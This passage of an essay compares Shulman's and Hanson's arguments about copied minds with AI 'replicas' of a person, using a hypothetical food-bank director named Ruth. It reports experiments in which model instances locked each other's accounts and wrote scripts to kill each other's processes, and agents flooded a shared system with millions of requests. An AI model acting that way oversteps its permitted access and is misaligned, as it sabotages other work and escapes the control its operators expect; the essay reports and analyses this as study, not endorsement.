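In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. An owner could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, start a copy for each short job and delete it afterwards. Workers who cared only about their own survival would resist, so groups that accepted deletion would be cheaper to run and come to dominate the market. The owner could also test one saved state exhaustively for loyalty, then make any number of copies with the same motives. Replacing each copy after a short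 time would prevent their values from drifting apart.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. Copies that learn different jobs also become less alike, and it may be hard to merge what they have learned before an owner resets them to one saved state. Hanson thought contracts and property rights could achieve most of the gains Shulman described, since the original mind could agree to a copy's terms before the copy was made.

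In one experiment, Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others. They soon treated each other as saboteurs, locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts to kill each other's processes. With two older models, most of the 120 runs ended by force or never settled, but 98% ended in a truce with the newer Mythos 5. Having the same character did not prevent the conflict, which supports Hanson. But the instances had conflicting instructions, so the experiment didn't test Shulman's case, in which the copies also share their aims.

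Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy of emulations, or "ems". Copying drives wages down to little more than the cost of the hardware, and most of the pay goes to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Most ems are temporary copies that end after a short task. Competition selects for people who are smart, conscientious, willing to work perhaps twelve hours a day and good at governing copies of themselves. A critic writing for Econlib (2016) thought Hanson had not taken selection far enough, and suggested that if only a tiny, hand-picked group gets copied, owners would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint.

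Several of these premises already hold for replicas. Copies are easy to make, and an operator can save, test, reset and delete them. Copies of the same replica also start with the same motives, whatever those are. A company that keeps replicas of its former employees could easily copy the least argumentative replica more than the others.

An emulation is a copy of a person's brain, which is a reason to think it has that person's motives. Shulman relies on this when he asks who would accept deletion. His answer depends on what people believe about survival, and he cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers believed, or leaned towards believing, that someone would survive being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere as an exact copy. Ruth's replica isn't a copy of her brain, so if it says that it doesn't mind being deleted, it may be expressing the Assistant's attitude or a guess about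 charity directors rather than Ruth's own view.

Hanson's picture depends even more on emulation. He assumes that brains are too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise an em usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. Intense competition can therefore favour some people's ems over others, but the ems remain recognisably human because nobody can redesign them. Engineers can change a replica, by contrast, as much as they like. If Ruth's scruples cost money, a competitor can train them out of her replica, or stop imitating Ruth and use the underlying model. Competition between replicas could therefore remove the source person's traits entirely.

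### What the copies should want

Even if a replica inherited Ruth's motives perfectly, she formed them as the only Ruth, and her record doesn't show her dealing with anyone who shares her memories and has an equal claim to her job. If she wants to run the food bank herself, a copy might want to run it personally, want some copy of Ruth to run it, or want the original Ruth to run it. For fifteen years, with only one Ruth, these wishes amounted to the same thing. A thousand copies with the first wish would be rivals, while those with the second could work as a team and those with the third would work for the original Ruth.

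Shulman considers someone who cares about the copies made from her but not about those made alongside her. He argues that if she makes two copies and cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other. That gives her a reason to change their motives before she starts them, because exact copies of her would each put their own future first.

Some of Ruth's habits are also reasonable only because one person has them. When a delivery is late, she phones the supplier every hour until someone answers. If a thousand copies did this, they would jam the line. Anthropic saw something similar when agents with no other way to coordinate had to share a system that could run only a few jobs. The agents flooded it with automated requests. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million and got 117 accepted. Ruth would presumably stop phoning if she knew that 999 others were doing it, but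 a replica that had learned the habit without the reason for it might keep phoning.

One copy of Ruth's replica might promise a school the van for Friday when another copy may already have promised it to the dairy. Ruth keeps her word, but her emails can't show whether a copy should treat another copy's promise as its own.

The engineer could ask Ruth such questions before making any copies and add her answers to the prompt. But Ruth would be deciding these things for the first time, so the copies would be following her new instructions rather than inherited motives.
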